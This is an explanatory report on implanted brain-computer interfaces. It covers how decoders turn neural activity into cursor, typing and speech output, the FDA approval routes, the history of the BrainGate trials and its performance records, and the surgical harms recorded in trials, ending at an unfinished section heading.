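# Implanted brain-computer interfaces: the path from paralysis trials to elective use, compared with AI timelines

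## How implanted brain-computer interfaces work and how the United States approves them

An implanted brain-computer interface (implanted BCI) is a surgically placed device that records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. Some versions also stimulate the brain. Almost everyone who has received one has severe paralysis from a spinal cord injury, a brainstem stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues (2023) note in *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* that in many such people, the brain areas that control movement and speech still work but have lost their connection to the muscles. The implant lets those areas control a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice instead. In the United States the technology is still experimental,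 and a person with paralysis who wants a long-term implant has to join a trial.

### From intention to cursor

Suppose a woman who can't move her hands wants to move a cursor to the right, so she tries to move her hand that way. Neurons in her motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls voluntary movement, fire electrical pulses, or spikes, each about a millisecond long. One neuron may fire fastest when she attempts a movement to the right, another when she attempts one upward. The pattern across dozens of neurons closely indicates the direction she intends, though no single neuron is enough to determine it.

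Each spike changes the voltage in the fluid around the cell by about a ten-thousandth of a volt. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre of the cell picks up the change. An amplifier enlarges it, a converter samples it thousands of times a second, and a processor counts how often the voltage on each electrode crosses a set threshold. The processor outputs a new list of these counts perhaps 50 times a second.

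The decoder, the software that translates recorded activity into a command, takes over from there. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

v = W f + b

Here f is the list of spike counts, v is the cursor's velocity (one number for left–right, one for up–down), W is a grid of weights and b is a constant correction. To find W and b, researchers show the user a cursor moving to known targets and ask her to attempt the same movement. This gives them many matched pairs of f and v, and they choose the values of W and b that predict v with the least error. A neuron that fires faster during rightward attempts gets a positive weight on rightward velocity.

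Decoders in daily use add smoothing so that one noisy reading does not jerk the cursor, and many use a neural network instead of the weighted sum. A separate classifier usually detects intended clicks. Even a mediocre decoder can be usable for cursor control because the user sees the cursor move and can correct errors as they happen. For speech, the user attempts to say words, the decoder estimates the intended speech sounds, and a language model picks the most likely sentence. The signals drift, so weights that fit well one day may fit worse a few days later, and someone then has to recalibrate the decoder.

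The sensor in BrainGate, an academic trial that began in 2004, is a platform 4 millimetres square with 96 electrodes. According to Rubin and colleagues, the surgeon lays the platform on the cortex and a pneumatic inserter drives the electrodes through the brain's innermost membrane into the upper layers of tissue. A bundle of gold wires runs to a pedestal, a connector that is screwed to the skull and protrudes through the skin. A cable or wireless transmitter then carries the signals to a signal processor, the decoding computers and the output device. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, puts more of the hardware inside the body. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, a robot inserts flexible electrode threads into the brain, and the N1 implant that collects their signals sits in the skull.

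### Where the electrodes sit

An electrode far from a neuron picks up its signal mixed with those of thousands of others, and each layer of tissue in between blurs the signals further. This explains much of the difference between the main designs. The dura, mentioned in the table below, is the tough outer membrane covering the brain.

| Position | What it can record | What surgery it needs |
|---|---|---|
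| In the cortex (intracortical electrode) | Spikes from single neurons, and the summed voltage of cells nearby | An opening in the skull and the dura; electrodes penetrate brain tissue |
| On the brain, under the dura (surface electrode) | Summed activity of the many neurons under each contact; seldom single spikes | An opening in the skull and the dura; contacts rest on the brain |
| On the dura (surface electrode) | The same summed activity, weaker and more blurred | An opening in the skull; the dura stays closed |
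| In a vein next to the brain (endovascular electrode) | Summed activity through the vein wall, usually from few contacts | A catheter through a neck vein; the skull stays closed |

Signal quality roughly improves toward the top of the table, but it is less certain that surgery gets safer toward the bottom. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) argue in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that surface electrodes carry different long-term risks, not necessarily lower ones. Intracortical electrodes can injure small blood vessels and tissue. Surface systems avoid the multiple penetrating tracks, but the surgeon still has to open the skull, fix the array in place and perhaps remove it later. An endovascular electrode can narrow or block the vein that holds it. Participants in SWITCH, a trial of an endovascular device, took two anti-clotting drugs for three months and then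 aspirin until the end of the first year.

A blurrier signal can still support a demanding task. Xing and colleagues list spelling and streaming speech among the results from surface systems. Endovascular electrodes are also limited to places with a wide enough vein.

### Measuring performance

Cursor studies usually report bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among 32 carries five bits. In a common version of the test the user selects targets on a grid, and researchers compute

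bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

where N is the number of targets. They subtract one from N because one key has to serve as "delete", and they subtract the wrong selections because each mistake costs a further selection to undo. If wrong selections outnumber correct ones, the score is zero. A user who makes 30 correct and 3 wrong selections in a minute on a grid of 33 targets therefore scores 5 × 27 ÷ 60, or 2.25 bits per second. The result depends on the size of the grid and on the exact formula, so scores from different laboratories compare only loosely.

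In typing studies, a "word" means five characters, including spaces, so 40 characters a minute is 8 words per minute. Speech studies count actual words. Ordinary English conversation runs at about 150 words per minute.

A decoder's speed means little unless its output is accurate. Word error rate measures accuracy as the number of words the decoder got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words the user meant to say. If a user intends "please bring me some cold water" and the screen shows "please bring me some old", the decoder has made one substitution and one omission in six words, an error rate of 33%. Vocabulary size also matters, because a 5% error rate is much harder to achieve with a whole dictionary than with a list of 50 words.

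### Permission to run a trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Its examples for consumers include tongue depressors in Class I, dialysis equipment and many catheters in Class II, and mechanical heart valves and implantable infusion pumps in Class III. A long-term brain implant would ordinarily belong in Class III. The class largely determines how a company may bring the device to market, but the company first needs evidence from human trials, which require an investigational device exemption (IDE).

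An IDE permits only the testing of an unapproved device in people. If an implant could cause serious harm, the sponsor (the company or institution that initiates the trial) needs approval from both the FDA and the institutional review board, or ethics committee, responsible for each site, according to the FDA's *IDE Approval Process*. If the FDA does not answer within 30 days, the application counts as approved. The device must carry a label that limits it to investigational use, every participant must sign a consent form, and the sponsor may not promote or commercialise the device.

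Under the FDA's *IDE Application* rules, a sponsor seeking to start a trial must give reason to believe that the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge to be gained outweigh the risks. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests, animal studies and any earlier human experience. The FDA may approve the application outright or with conditions, which the sponsor must address within 45 days while enrolment goes ahead. It may also approve a trial in stages, so that results from a small first group can settle an open question before more people join.

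As the FDA (2014) explains in its guidance on investigational device exemption (IDE) decisions, Congress has barred the agency from refusing an IDE because the trial may not support marketing the device or because the company may need a different trial later. FDA staff can give advice about the design, including changes they think a later marketing application may require. A company can therefore hold an approved IDE for a trial that, even if everything goes well, will not be enough to let it sell the device.

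An early feasibility study is the first and smallest type of trial under an IDE. The FDA's *Early Feasibility Studies (EFS) Program* covers devices whose design may still change. The agency may accept less laboratory and animal data than it would for a larger trial if the investigators protect participants in other ways, such as closer monitoring. In a set of answers for sponsors, the FDA gives 15 people as an example size but sets no fixed limit. Brain-implant trials are often smaller. Xing and colleagues cite a count of 67 implanted participants in 28 long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, an average of 2.4 per trial.

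Once the design is final or nearly final, a company may run a traditional feasibility study to collect preliminary results for planning the next trial, or go straight to a pivotal trial. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, the FDA defines a pivotal trial as one that collects definitive evidence of a device's safety and effectiveness for a stated use, typically in a statistically justified number of people. This means the researchers calculate beforehand how many participants they need to tell a real effect from chance. A pivotal trial of an unapproved implant still runs under an IDE, and the device remains unavailable to the public.

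### Permission to sell

Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for Class III devices. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls it the "most stringent type of device marketing application". The company must supply enough valid scientific evidence to assure the FDA that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. For an implant, this evidence includes laboratory and animal studies of toxicity, the body's reaction to the materials, and wear. It also includes clinical data on complications, device failures and replacements, and each participant's results. PMA is the natural route for a permanent implant that penetrates the brain. Approval covers the use that the company studied and put in its application, so a PMA for people with paralysis would not let the company market the same implant to anyone else.

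De Novo classification is for lower-risk devices that have no similar device on the market to compare them with. The FDA must be able to reasonably assure the device's safety and effectiveness through general rules for all devices and, where necessary, special requirements such as particular tests or labels. The company must also show that probable benefits outweigh probable risks, using clinical data where relevant. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* sets a goal of 150 review days, excluding the time a company takes to answer a formal request for more information, which can be up to 180 days. A review can therefore last 330 days, about eleven months, and still meet the goal. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in Class III, and the company generally has to apply for a PMA or return with better data.

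The FDA used De Novo in 2021 for a powered arm exerciser controlled by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up brain signals through the scalp and needs no surgery. In April 2025 it also granted De Novo to an implant, Epi-Minder's Minder, an EEG recorder that surgeons place under the scalp and outside the skull. Minder is listed among the authorised devices in the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*. It is doubtful that a device that sits in or on the brain for years could pass the same test.

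A De Novo grant can also help competitors, because later devices can use the new one as their point of comparison in a 510(k). Under the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* rules, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise a new kind of safety or effectiveness question, and the data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Bench tests can be enough. The FDA usually decides within 90 days, and a device that succeeds is "cleared". The FDA (2025) cleared Precision Neuroscience's surface electrode by this route for less than 30 days' use. The product includes no software, so the clearance does not cover a decoder.

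The humanitarian device exemption (HDE) is for devices that treat small groups of patients. The condition must affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States, according to the FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption* page, and no comparable device may be on the market except another humanitarian one. The applicant must show probable benefit, rather than the reasonable assurance of effectiveness that a PMA requires. The FDA has 75 days to decide, compared with 180 for a PMA that does not go to an outside panel, according to its *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market*. The exemption also restricts profit, requires ethics-committee oversight at every hospital that uses the device, and requires a label stating that the device's effectiveness for that use has not been demonstrated. An implant for a narrow group, such as people with a rare cause of near-total paralysis, might qualify,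 but one for paralysis in general would not.

### What Breakthrough designation changes

Companies often announce that the FDA has given their implant Breakthrough designation. Despite its name, the designation is not a route to marketing authorization. A company can request it at any time before submitting a marketing application if the device promises more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and meets at least one further criterion. The FDA decides before the main evidence is available, so it requires only a "reasonable expectation" that the device could provide this benefit, according to the NIH's *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023). Companies can support the request with published articles, preliminary studies or even design documents.

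Designation gives the company short rounds of discussion with FDA experts, the chance to agree a trial protocol in advance, and priority review of later submissions, including IDE applications. The standards for safety and effectiveness do not change. By the end of 2025 the FDA had granted 1,246 designations, and 185 Breakthrough devices, about 15%, had marketing authorisation. Many of the others are still in development, so this is not a success rate, but it does show that designation alone is little indication that a product is on sale.

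### "FDA approval" in a headline

"FDA approval" is often the correct term, but it can mislead because the FDA uses "approval" for favourable decisions on both investigational device exemptions (IDEs) and premarket approval applications (PMAs). An approved IDE lets a company enrol a limited number of people in a trial, while an approved PMA lets it sell the device. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) uses the word in the first sense, for Neuralink's LINK trial, but a reader who misses the word "trial" may think the company can now sell the implant. Silverman said that the implant remains investigational and that even a successful trial would not automatically bring permission to market it.

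Readers can quickly check the type of submission by its document number. PMA numbers begin with P, De Novo requests with DEN, 510(k)s with K and humanitarian exemptions with H. If a story mentions recruiting participants and includes none of these numbers, it is almost certainly about an IDE.

### Restorative and elective use

So far every use has been medical. A restorative implant is meant to give back a function lost to injury or disease, even if it does so by a different path. For example, someone who types through an implant has regained communication, though her hands still do not move. An elective enhancement implant is one that a healthy person chooses in order to gain an ability. The two could use identical hardware, but they differ in who receives the implant and why. A paralysed user who became faster with a cursor than most people are with a mouse would still have a restorative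 implant.

The distinction matters legally because the FDA permits a device for a particular intended use. A company that already sold an implant for paralysis and wanted to market it to healthy people would be proposing a new use. It might have to go back almost to the start, since the FDA considers marketed devices with a proposed new indication suitable for an early feasibility study. Breakthrough designation and the humanitarian exemption, which can help restorative devices, would be unavailable because both require a disease or condition. In its IDE application, the company would also have to weigh the risks of brain surgery against the benefits to healthy people.

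Three dates therefore need separate estimates. The first, approval for paralysis, is when the FDA first allows a company to sell an implanted BCI for long-term use by people with paralysis. Any of the four marketing routes would count, but not a trial authorisation or a clearance for a temporary electrode. The second, first healthy recipient, is when a company first implants its device in a person with no medical need. This could happen in a trial or in another country, well before anyone is allowed to advertise the operation. The third, approved enhancement use, is when a regulator in any country first allows a company to sell an implant to healthy people for enhancement.

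## University trials from 1998 to 2026: from moving a cursor to producing speech

Philip Kennedy, a neurologist with a small company called Neural Signals, began implanting BCIs in people in 1998, according to *Summary of over Fifty Years with Brain-Computer Interfaces*. His electrode was a glass cone 1.5 millimetres long that held two gold wires and a substance to attract nerve fibres. A 2024 review, *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, reports that fibres grew into the cone in the weeks after surgery and that the signal became stable within about three months. The first recipient, a woman with late-stage ALS, learned to move a cursor up and down. Her implant worked for 76 days, until the last days of her life.

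Kennedy implanted several more patients and, years later, had electrodes put into his own brain. One patient, a man who could answer questions only with his eyes after a brainstem stroke, received the electrode in 2004 at age 22. Researchers made their last recordings from it ten years later, according to *Histological Confirmation of Myelinated Neural Filaments*. The design was durable, but two wires can pick up signals from only a few neurons, and each device was custom-made.

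### The company that expected to sell an implant by 2009

Cyberkinetics, a Massachusetts company founded in 2001 to commercialise research from Brown University and elsewhere, could manufacture the Utah array in quantity. Richard Normann had developed this electrode, a grid of 100 silicon needles, at the University of Utah. In 2004 the FDA granted the company an investigational device exemption, which allowed it to test the device in people, and surgeons implanted the first BrainGate participant that June. The company went public in October by merging with Trafalgar Ventures, a shell company.

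In its *Form 8-K* (2004), a filing for investors, Cyberkinetics said it expected to launch BrainGate in three to five years, between 2007 and 2009. It planned to follow five patients for 12 months and then run further trials. It was considering a humanitarian exemption for the first version, which had a connector through the skin, and planned to seek premarket approval (PMA) for a fully implanted successor. The company had 32 employees and estimated that more than 150,000 Americans had partial or complete quadriplegia.

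The forecast was badly wrong. More than 20 years later, no such implant had become part of standard clinical practice, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025).

Cyberkinetics left because it ran out of money, and there is no sign that the implant had failed. *Researchers and Entrepreneurs Move to Revive BrainGate* (Pope, 2010) reports that the company's share price began to fall in 2006, which left it unable to raise funds. In 2008 it sold the business that made the arrays for $982,000. BioWorld quoted the chief executive, Timothy Surgenor, as saying that the priority was now Andara, an electrical stimulator for recent spinal injuries. According to Xconomy's *Cyberkinetics Loses Energy*, the company withdrew from the BrainGate trial but ran out of money while waiting for the FDA to approve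 Andara. It sold the rights to Andara for $350,000 and, in April 2009, the BrainGate patents and trademark for just under $1 million. The three sales raised less than $2.4 million in total.

John Donoghue, the Brown neuroscientist who co-founded the company, left its board in October 2008 and continued the research with federal and charitable funding. Four people had enrolled in the company's trial, according to Tufts University's *Project History and Clinical Research*. In May 2009 the FDA granted a new IDE for an academic successor, BrainGate2, which the neurologist Leigh Hochberg directs from Massachusetts General Hospital. Stanford, Case Western Reserve, Emory and the University of California, Davis later joined. Blackrock, which bought the array business, continued to supply the electrodes.

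This arrangement has produced a great deal of research. Of the 112 studies that Dohle's team reviewed, 43 came from BrainGate groups, and Rubin and colleagues drew their safety data from the same trial. But a university team that publishes a record has no product to submit to the FDA, and for years after 2009 hardly anyone was preparing one.

### Cursors, robotic arms and keyboards

The first BrainGate participant was Matt Nagle, a 25-year-old whose spinal cord had been severed by a knife three years earlier. Researchers did not yet know whether the motor cortex would still produce usable signals after years without movement. Hochberg, Serruya and colleagues (2006) found in *Neuronal ensemble control of prosthetic devices by a human with tetraplegia* that Nagle's did, from the first session. They recorded from 96 electrodes and used a linear decoder of the kind described earlier. They fitted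 the decoder while Nagle imagined his hand following a cursor that a technician moved with a mouse.

Nagle then had to move a cursor from the centre of the screen to one of four targets. Across six sessions he hit the target 73% to 95% of the time, taking 2.5 seconds on average, while three able-bodied people with a mouse took 1.1 seconds. He also opened simulated e-mail, changed television settings, and opened and closed a prosthetic hand. The cursor wobbled and was hard to hold still. A second participant had less accurate control, and in both men an apparent electrical fault later reduced the number of usable signals.

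*Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia* (Hochberg, Bacher and colleagues, 2012) reported on two participants, each with a 96-electrode array, who used brain signals to move robotic arms in three dimensions. Brown University (2012) announced this as a first for people with tetraplegia. The participants tried to grasp foam targets on flexible supports. With the better of two arms, one succeeded in 46% of attempts and the other in 62%. The participant with the 46% success rate, whose implant was already five years old, also used an arm to drink coffee from a bottle.

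In 2013 Collinger and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh gave a 52-year-old woman two arrays with a total of 192 electrodes. After 13 weeks she could control seven movements of a robotic arm at once: three directions of travel, three rotations of the wrist, and grasp. She completed about 92% of target-based reaches. More recently, researchers have decoded the movements of individual fingers. The participant in *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025) reached 76 finger targets a minute and flew a virtual quadcopter through an obstacle course. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues, 2026) focused on the participant's own hand instead of a robotic one.

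For someone who cannot speak, typing matters more than any of this. In a 2017 study by Pandarinath and colleagues, part of the BrainGate2 trial, three people typed by moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard. Two had 192 electrodes and one had 96. They typed about 39, 32 and 14 correct characters a minute, or 8, 6 and 3 words. These speeds are low but useful. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* (Khan, Kallis and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 72% of people with ALS said they would be satisfied with 15 to 19 correct characters a minute. Part of the gain came from the keyboard, where a layout that puts common letters close together made typing up to 1.3 times faster than QWERTY.

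### Handwriting and speech

Cursor typing is slow because the user has to move the cursor to each letter and stop on it. In 2021, Willett and colleagues at Stanford avoided this by asking one of the 2017 typists, a man with a spinal cord injury and 192 electrodes, to attempt to write letters by hand. Each letter requires a different sequence of pen strokes, so the brain activity for each letter changes over time in a different way. This makes letters easier to tell apart than straight movements toward keys. He wrote 90 characters, or 18 words, a minute, with about 6% of characters wrong.

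People speak several times as fast as they write. To record the signals for decoding speech, surgeons place electrodes over or in the brain areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. Two teams published large advances in August 2023. Willett's team decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words per minute from 128 intracortical electrodes. The word error rate was 23.8% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 9.1% with a vocabulary of 50. Metzger and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco used a sheet of 253 surface electrodes in a woman who had lost her speech to a brainstem stroke. They reached 78 words per minute with a 25% error rate, using a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and their system also drove a talking avatar.

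When one word in four is wrong, a listener can often follow the subject but cannot rely on the details. In 2024, Card and colleagues at UC Davis largely solved this problem for a man with ALS who had 256 intracortical electrodes in his speech areas. His word error rate over eight months was 2.5% with the 125,000-word vocabulary, although he spoke at only about 32 words per minute.

### How software raised the speeds

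The electrodes changed little over this period. Nagle's array in 2004 had needles one millimetre long. The UC Davis participant's arrays, implanted in 2023, came from the same product line, with needles 1.5 millimetres long and a different coating. He had four arrays, so the number of electrodes rose from 96 to 256, less than a threefold increase. Text output rose from about 8 words per minute in 2017 to more than 50.

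Neural networks made much of this possible because they solve a problem that the weighted sum cannot. A cursor decoder learns from pairs of brain activity and known movement. When a person who cannot speak clearly attempts a sentence, researchers know which words they asked for, but not when the person attempted each sound. They therefore train the network to increase the total probability it assigns to the correct sequence of sounds, added up over every possible timing, and the network finds the timing as it learns.

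The most detailed description of such a system comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, who followed the same UC Davis participant for nearly two years. Two measurements from each of 256 electrodes give the network 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs a probability for each of 39 English speech sounds and for silence. A language model then searches for the sentence that best fits both those sounds and ordinary English. In simplified form, each candidate sentence s gets a score:

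score(s) = log P_brain(s) + λ log P_language(s)

P_brain is how well the sounds of s match the network's output, P_language is how likely s is as English, and λ sets how much weight English gets. Suppose the user attempts "turn on the heat". The network slightly prefers "heed" (0.5) to "heat" (0.4), but the language model gives "heed" a probability of 0.0001 after "turn on the" and "heat" 0.02. With λ = 1, "heat" wins by 160 to 1. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

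The handwriting experiment shows most clearly how much a language model adds, because the brain signals were the same with and without it. When Willett's team later ran the recorded output through a general-purpose autocorrect, errors fell from about 6% of characters to under 1%.

The drawback is that a wrong sentence still comes out as fairly fluent English. One of the UC Davis participant's sentences appeared as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated only "mostly correct", but a listener who did not know him might have believed it.

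Software also reduced the daily work of keeping the system accurate. The Davis decoder retrains itself in the background as the participant talks. On day 600 the team replaced its recurrent network, which processes a signal step by step, with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The typical wait for a finished sentence fell from 2.7 seconds to 1.8. The team did not formally compare the two networks' accuracy, so the accuracy gain that followed may also have had other causes. For the cursor, a recurrent network replaced a linear decoder and cut daily calibration from about 17 minutes to 9.

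But AI accounts for only part of the increase. The 2017 typing speeds did not depend on neural networks, and the cursor in the 2026 system reached 2.9 bits per second, about the same as earlier cursors controlled from the hand area. The big jumps in speed came when researchers switched from pointing to writing and then to speech. Neural networks made those switches practical, but the extra electrodes and their new positions also helped, and no study has separated the contributions.

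### Use at home

Until 2024 the UC Davis participant could use his implant only when a researcher came to connect it. After a change to the trial's investigational device exemption, his carers could connect it themselves from day 281 after surgery. His average use rose from 3.7 hours a day to 9.5, and he used the system on 364 of the next 397 days. He kept a full-time job, and by the end of the study he had used the system for more than 3,800 hours and produced almost two million words. He averaged 56 words per minute, compared with about 6 using a head-controlled mouse before the implant.

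In late tests with prompted sentences, the decoder got 99.2% of words right. When the participant composed his own sentences at home, it got only 53.3% of them exactly right at first, and he corrected another 12.9%. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so about 92% should have been perfect if errors were independent and word accuracy had stayed at 99.2%. The result was lower partly because most of the home data came from the older network. The participant had also switched from voicing his words to mouthing them silently, which was faster and less tiring but gave only 96.5% word accuracy in tests. At that accuracy, the same calculation gives about 68%. Fatigue and unusual topics probably account for part of the remaining gap.

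The equipment is still far from a consumer product. Two connectors protrude through his skin, four networked computers sit on a wheeled cart, and setup takes his carers about 20 minutes a day. He also uses an eye tracker for the on-screen menus, and it works better than the implant for some tasks. On a grid of large buttons, he selected targets at 2.6 bits per second by gaze and 1.7 by neural cursor. With small targets, he managed 0.8 by gaze and 2.9 by cursor.

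Other groups have tried to make home use easier by removing the cable or giving the decoder a simpler task. Simeral, Hosman and colleagues (2021), in *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface*, replaced the cable with a wireless transmitter. At Johns Hopkins University, Candrea, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling*, gave a man with ALS 128 surface electrodes and decoded a single attempted grasp as a click. Rows and letters lit up in turn, and he clicked on the ones he wanted. He spelled only 10.2 characters a minute, about 2 words, but the decoder ran for 90 days without retraining. With the same man, Luo, Angrick and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, decoded six spoken commands such as "up" and "enter"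 with a median accuracy of 91% over three months, also without recalibration. Both teams tested in supervised sessions, so they showed that the decoder was stable enough for home use, but not yet that the man could use the system without the researchers.

### Speech and gesture together

People gesture while they talk, and a decoder that handles only one behaviour at a time can fail when the user does both. Brosler, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this at UC San Francisco with high-density surface electrodes in *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*. The study had three participants, two of whom did the experiments that combined speech and gesture.

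Decoders trained on speech alone or gestures alone missed 15% of combined attempts in one participant and 35% in the other. When a participant attempted only one of the two behaviours, the decoder for the other behaviour wrongly responded in 31% of trials for one person and 76% for the other. The team added combined attempts to the training data and taught each decoder to treat the other behaviour as rest. The median false-response rate fell to zero, and misses fell below 5%.

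One participant, who has ALS, then controlled a full-body avatar live, choosing one of ten phrases and one of ten gestures at the same time. The system got 70% of the phrases and 66% of the gestures right, compared with about 9% for guessing. If the two kinds of error were independent, both outputs would be right a little under half the time. Offline accuracy was about the same for pairings of phrase and gesture that were missing from the decoder's training data, so a larger vocabulary would not require practice with every combination.

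### The results side by side

Healthy people type 36 words per minute on a smartphone and speak 160 in conversation, according to Dohle and colleagues, while Khan and colleagues put natural speech at 120 to 150. In a 2018 study by Dhakal and colleagues, 168,000 volunteers averaged 52 words per minute on an ordinary keyboard.

| Year and study | People | Electrodes | Task | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
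| 2006, Hochberg and colleagues | 1 | 96 | Cursor to one of four targets | 2.5 seconds per target | 73–95% of targets hit |
| 2012, Hochberg and colleagues | 2 | 96 each | Grasp a target with a robotic arm | Slower than a natural reach | 46% and 62% of attempts, better arm |
| 2013, Collinger and colleagues | 1 | 192 | Robotic arm, seven movements | No typing equivalent | About 92% of reaches |
| 2017, Pandarinath and colleagues | 3 | 96 or 192 | Typing by cursor | 3–8 words per minute | Errors already deducted from speed |
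| 2021, Willett and colleagues | 1 | 192 | Attempted handwriting | 18 words per minute | 6% of characters wrong |
| 2023, Willett and colleagues | 1 | 128 | Speech, 125,000 words | 62 words per minute | 24% of words wrong |
| 2023, Metzger and colleagues | 1 | 253 (surface) | Speech, 1,024 words | 78 words per minute | 25% of words wrong |
| 2024, Card and colleagues | 1 | 256 | Speech, 125,000 words | About 32 words per minute | 2.5% of words wrong |
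| 2026, Card and colleagues | 1 | 256 | Own conversation at home | 56 words per minute | 53% of sentences right at once |
| 2026, Brosler and colleagues | 1 | High-density surface grid | Ten phrases and ten gestures together | No typing equivalent | 70% of phrases, 66% of gestures |
| Healthy people | – | None | Smartphone typing | 36 words per minute | – |
| Healthy people | – | None | Keyboard typing | 52 words per minute | – |
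| Healthy people | – | None | Conversation | 120–160 words per minute | – |

The best implants now produce text faster than most people type, but at no more than half the speed of conversation. That is a large gain for someone who cannot speak. A healthy person can already dictate to a phone at speaking speed, so none of these implants would yet let them enter text faster.

The table lists records, so it doesn't show what a typical patient could expect. Its ten implant rows cover only 11 people, because one man appears in both 2017 and 2021 and another in both 2024 and 2026. Dohle and colleagues found that 71 of the 112 studies they reviewed had a single participant, and they could identify only 80 people worldwide who had ever received such an implant for motor impairment. Results can also differ widely between people. In the 2017 study, the fastest typist was almost three times as fast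 as the slowest. A person's disease, remaining movement and exact electrode positions could all affect performance, but there have been too few participants to tell how much.

The rows also measure different things. Copying a prompted sentence is easier than speaking one's own, and the vocabularies range from ten phrases to 125,000 words. Teams have more reason to publish a record than a participant's disappointing results. Only 18% of the studies in Dohle's review assessed a clinical outcome, such as independence in daily life, so most of these systems have good measurements of decoder performance but poor measurements of how much they helped the user.

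## Surgical and medical harm recorded since 2004

The trials behind these typing and speech records also supply most of the evidence on harm, which is likewise limited by the very small number of participants. The largest safety study, by Rubin and colleagues, covers the 14 people who received a BrainGate implant between 2004 and 2021. Six had a spinal cord injury, six had ALS and two had survived a brainstem stroke. Together they had the implants for 12,203 days, or 33.4 person-years, with individual implantations lasting from 296 days to almost five and a half years.

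### Seizures, a blood clot and sore skin

The investigators recorded 342 adverse events and judged 274 of them unrelated to the implant. Most of these were urinary infections, pneumonia, pressure sores and other problems common in people with tetraplegia. The other 68 were related to the device or its surgery, and six of those were serious. None of the 68 caused death or permanent disability or required surgeons to remove an implant. Six participants died while enrolled, all from their underlying disease.

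Of the 68 device-related events, 35 were irritation or other changes in the skin around the incision or the pedestal, the connector that protrudes through the scalp. Carers had often caused these problems by cleaning the site too vigorously, and the skin recovered once staff retrained them. One participant took oral antibiotics for a skin infection. Nobody developed an infection in the brain or bone, although every participant had a pedestal, usually for years.

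The seizures were more worrying. Two men, both with an earlier traumatic brain injury, had them four days after surgery. One had received no preventive medication because the protocol did not yet call for it. During his operation, the surgeon had noticed about 2 millilitres of blood around an array. The other man had been prescribed preventive medication but missed two doses while moving from hospital to home. Both recovered on an anti-seizure drug, had no more seizures and stayed in the trial. The protocol now includes a week of preventive medication, which may make seizures less likely in later participants.

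A third man, locked in by a brainstem stroke, had a far more dangerous episode over 18 months after his operation. His family woke to a ventilator alarm and found him unresponsive and in continuous seizure. Doctors gave him four anti-seizure drugs and intravenous anaesthetics, and the seizures had stopped by his fourth day in hospital. They never found the cause. The seizures began in the left temporal lobe, while the array was in the frontal lobe, which makes the array a somewhat less likely cause but does not rule it out. The team left the implant in place, partly because another operation might have provoked more seizures. He returned to research sessions about four months later.

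The pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, occurred because doctors stopped the participant's anticoagulant for the operation. He had had an embolism before, and they planned to restart the drug on day 14. He developed a new clot on day 3 and recovered after they restarted the drug. The electrodes did not cause the clot, but it should be counted because other people who take anticoagulants would face the same gap in treatment.

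Dividing the counts by 33.4 person-years gives these rates:

| Type of event | Count | Per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| All adverse events | 342 | 10.2 |
| Device-related | 68 | 2.0 |
| Device-related, skin only | 35 | 1.0 |
| Device-related and serious | 6 | 0.18 |

On average, a participant had a device-related serious adverse event once every 5.6 years. This figure is very uncertain because it is based on only six events. If the events occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval is 0.07 to 0.39 events per person-year, or one every 15 years to one every 2.5 years.

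The steady rate is a simplification. One participant had 17 of the 68 device-related events, and at least one had none. Surgical complications cluster in the first days, so their rate is better calculated per person than per year. Two of the 14 people had early seizures (14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 43%).

### Taking an implant out

Surgeons removed the arrays from five participants who had finished the trial, and only the pedestal from a sixth. A thin membrane had grown over every array. Three of the five removals went smoothly. In a woman who had carried her implant for more than five years, a piece of tissue about 5 millimetres square and 1 millimetre thick came out with the electrodes, and a laboratory found that it included the surface layer of her cortex. She went home the next day with no noticeable effect. In another participant, the dura had stuck so firmly to the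 brain that the surgeon thought it unsafe to retrieve the full length of two fine wires. A later scan suggested that a short piece of wire might have stayed behind, but that participant had no symptoms either.

These findings matter to anyone who might later want a newer model. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces* warns that when scar tissue binds a device to the brain, removing it can tear tissue or cause bleeding, and that there is no agreed removal procedure. Five removals with no lasting harm are encouraging, but two of them did not go entirely to plan.

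### Electrodes in a vein

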